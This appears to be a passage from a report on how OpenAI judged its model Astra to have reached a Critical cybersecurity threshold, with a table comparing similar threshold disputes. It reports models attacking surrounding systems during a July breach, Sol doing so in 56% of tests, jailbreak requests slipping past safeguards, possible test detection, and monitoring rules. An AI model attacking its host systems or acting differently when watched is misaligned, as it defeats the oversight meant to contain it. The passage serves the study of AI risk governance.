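| Internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Doubt about whether Astra was Critical | From 7 August; much of it still paused on 18 August; no end date given | Moving each piece of work to a more secure environment |
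| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | The need for a safer training environment and more evidence of alignment | On hold by 18 August, restarted on 28 August | New safety and security requirements |

The two-week pause was probably not a result of the Astra finding. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the breach and Astra as reasons for slowing down, but *Path to Astra* (2026), which it published on 1 September, dates the pause to the aftermath of the breach. OpenAI also continued some Astra training and testing that already met the stricter rules.

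By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unknown flaws during the test. In sessions led by experts, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when the computer's browser opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a well-protected operating system. A working attack directly proves that a model can build one, so this evidence was much stronger than a high test score alone.

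OpenAI eventually concluded that Astra was dangerous, but it had restarted its largest training run four days earlier, after satisfying itself that the risk was contained. While it was still unsure about the capability, it paused only the work that fell short of its new security rules. By the time it was sure, it judged the safeguards sufficient for release, so it never had to apply its pledge to halt development entirely.

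The evidence for the safeguards was weaker than the evidence for the capability. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disallowed requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in 12 still got past this first layer of protection. In tests modelled on the July breach, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI did not give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on how often Astra would attack. Astra might also have detected that it was being tested.

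OpenAI now requires proof of safety for individual alerts. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Stopping one task loses little, so the company can tolerate many false alarms, but it estimates that the monitoring itself adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

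Outsiders can easily mistake a precaution for a finding that a system has crossed a threshold. On 25 August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had said Astra "hit" the threshold, but the company did not reach that conclusion until a week later. Altman had blurred the same distinction in February.

### The disputes compared

OpenAI settled the Astra question in 26 days. It could run many of the tests by computer, and the paused work gave it a reason to hurry, but one case isn't enough to tell which mattered more. It had no such reason with GPT-5.3-Codex, which stayed in use while the company worked on a better test of autonomy.

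Only two of the disputes in the table ended in a clear answer, and in both the company found that its model had crossed the threshold. One reason is that a single test result can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. Another is that critics have little left to dispute once a company agrees with them.

| Question | Main evidence | Burden of proof | Standard of evidence | Interim default | Doubt arose | Settled |
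|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could Claude Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | Saturated tests; survey of 16 staff | Anthropic, to show safety | Far enough below the threshold, in its executives' judgement | In use, with a published safety argument | By early February 2026 | Never; Anthropic replaced the threshold on 24 February |
| Was the risk from automated research at Anthropic very low? | February risk report | Anthropic, but failure had no set consequence | Adequate support, in METR's judgement | In use | METR's review, 8 May | Open when newer models took over |
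| Was the misalignment risk at Anthropic low? | August risk report; METR's access to withheld examples | Anthropic, to show safety, as a recommendation | "Strong argument" | In use | METR's review, 20 October | Open |
| Had AI progress at Anthropic doubled? | METR's estimate of about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3 | Those who said it had | Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling | Development continued | Publicly by 5 November | 10 November: Anthropic determined that it had crossed |
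| Was GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity? | Passed all three of OpenAI's tests; failed Irregular's hardest set | OpenAI, to show safety | Ability to rule out High | Released with safeguards | 5 February | Never; OpenAI treated it as High |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex have long-range autonomy? | Substitute tests and expert judgement | Critics, to show danger | No agreed cut-off | In use without the further safeguards | 5 February | Open |
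| Were the models in the July breach Critical? | The attack on Hugging Face | Critics, to show danger | None stated | Sol kept its High rating; OpenAI paused some research | By 25 July | OpenAI did not rate either as Critical; critics' questions remain open |
| Was Astra Critical? | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | OpenAI, to show safety | Ability to rule out Critical | Some work paused, some continued | 6 August | 1 September: OpenAI found that it was |
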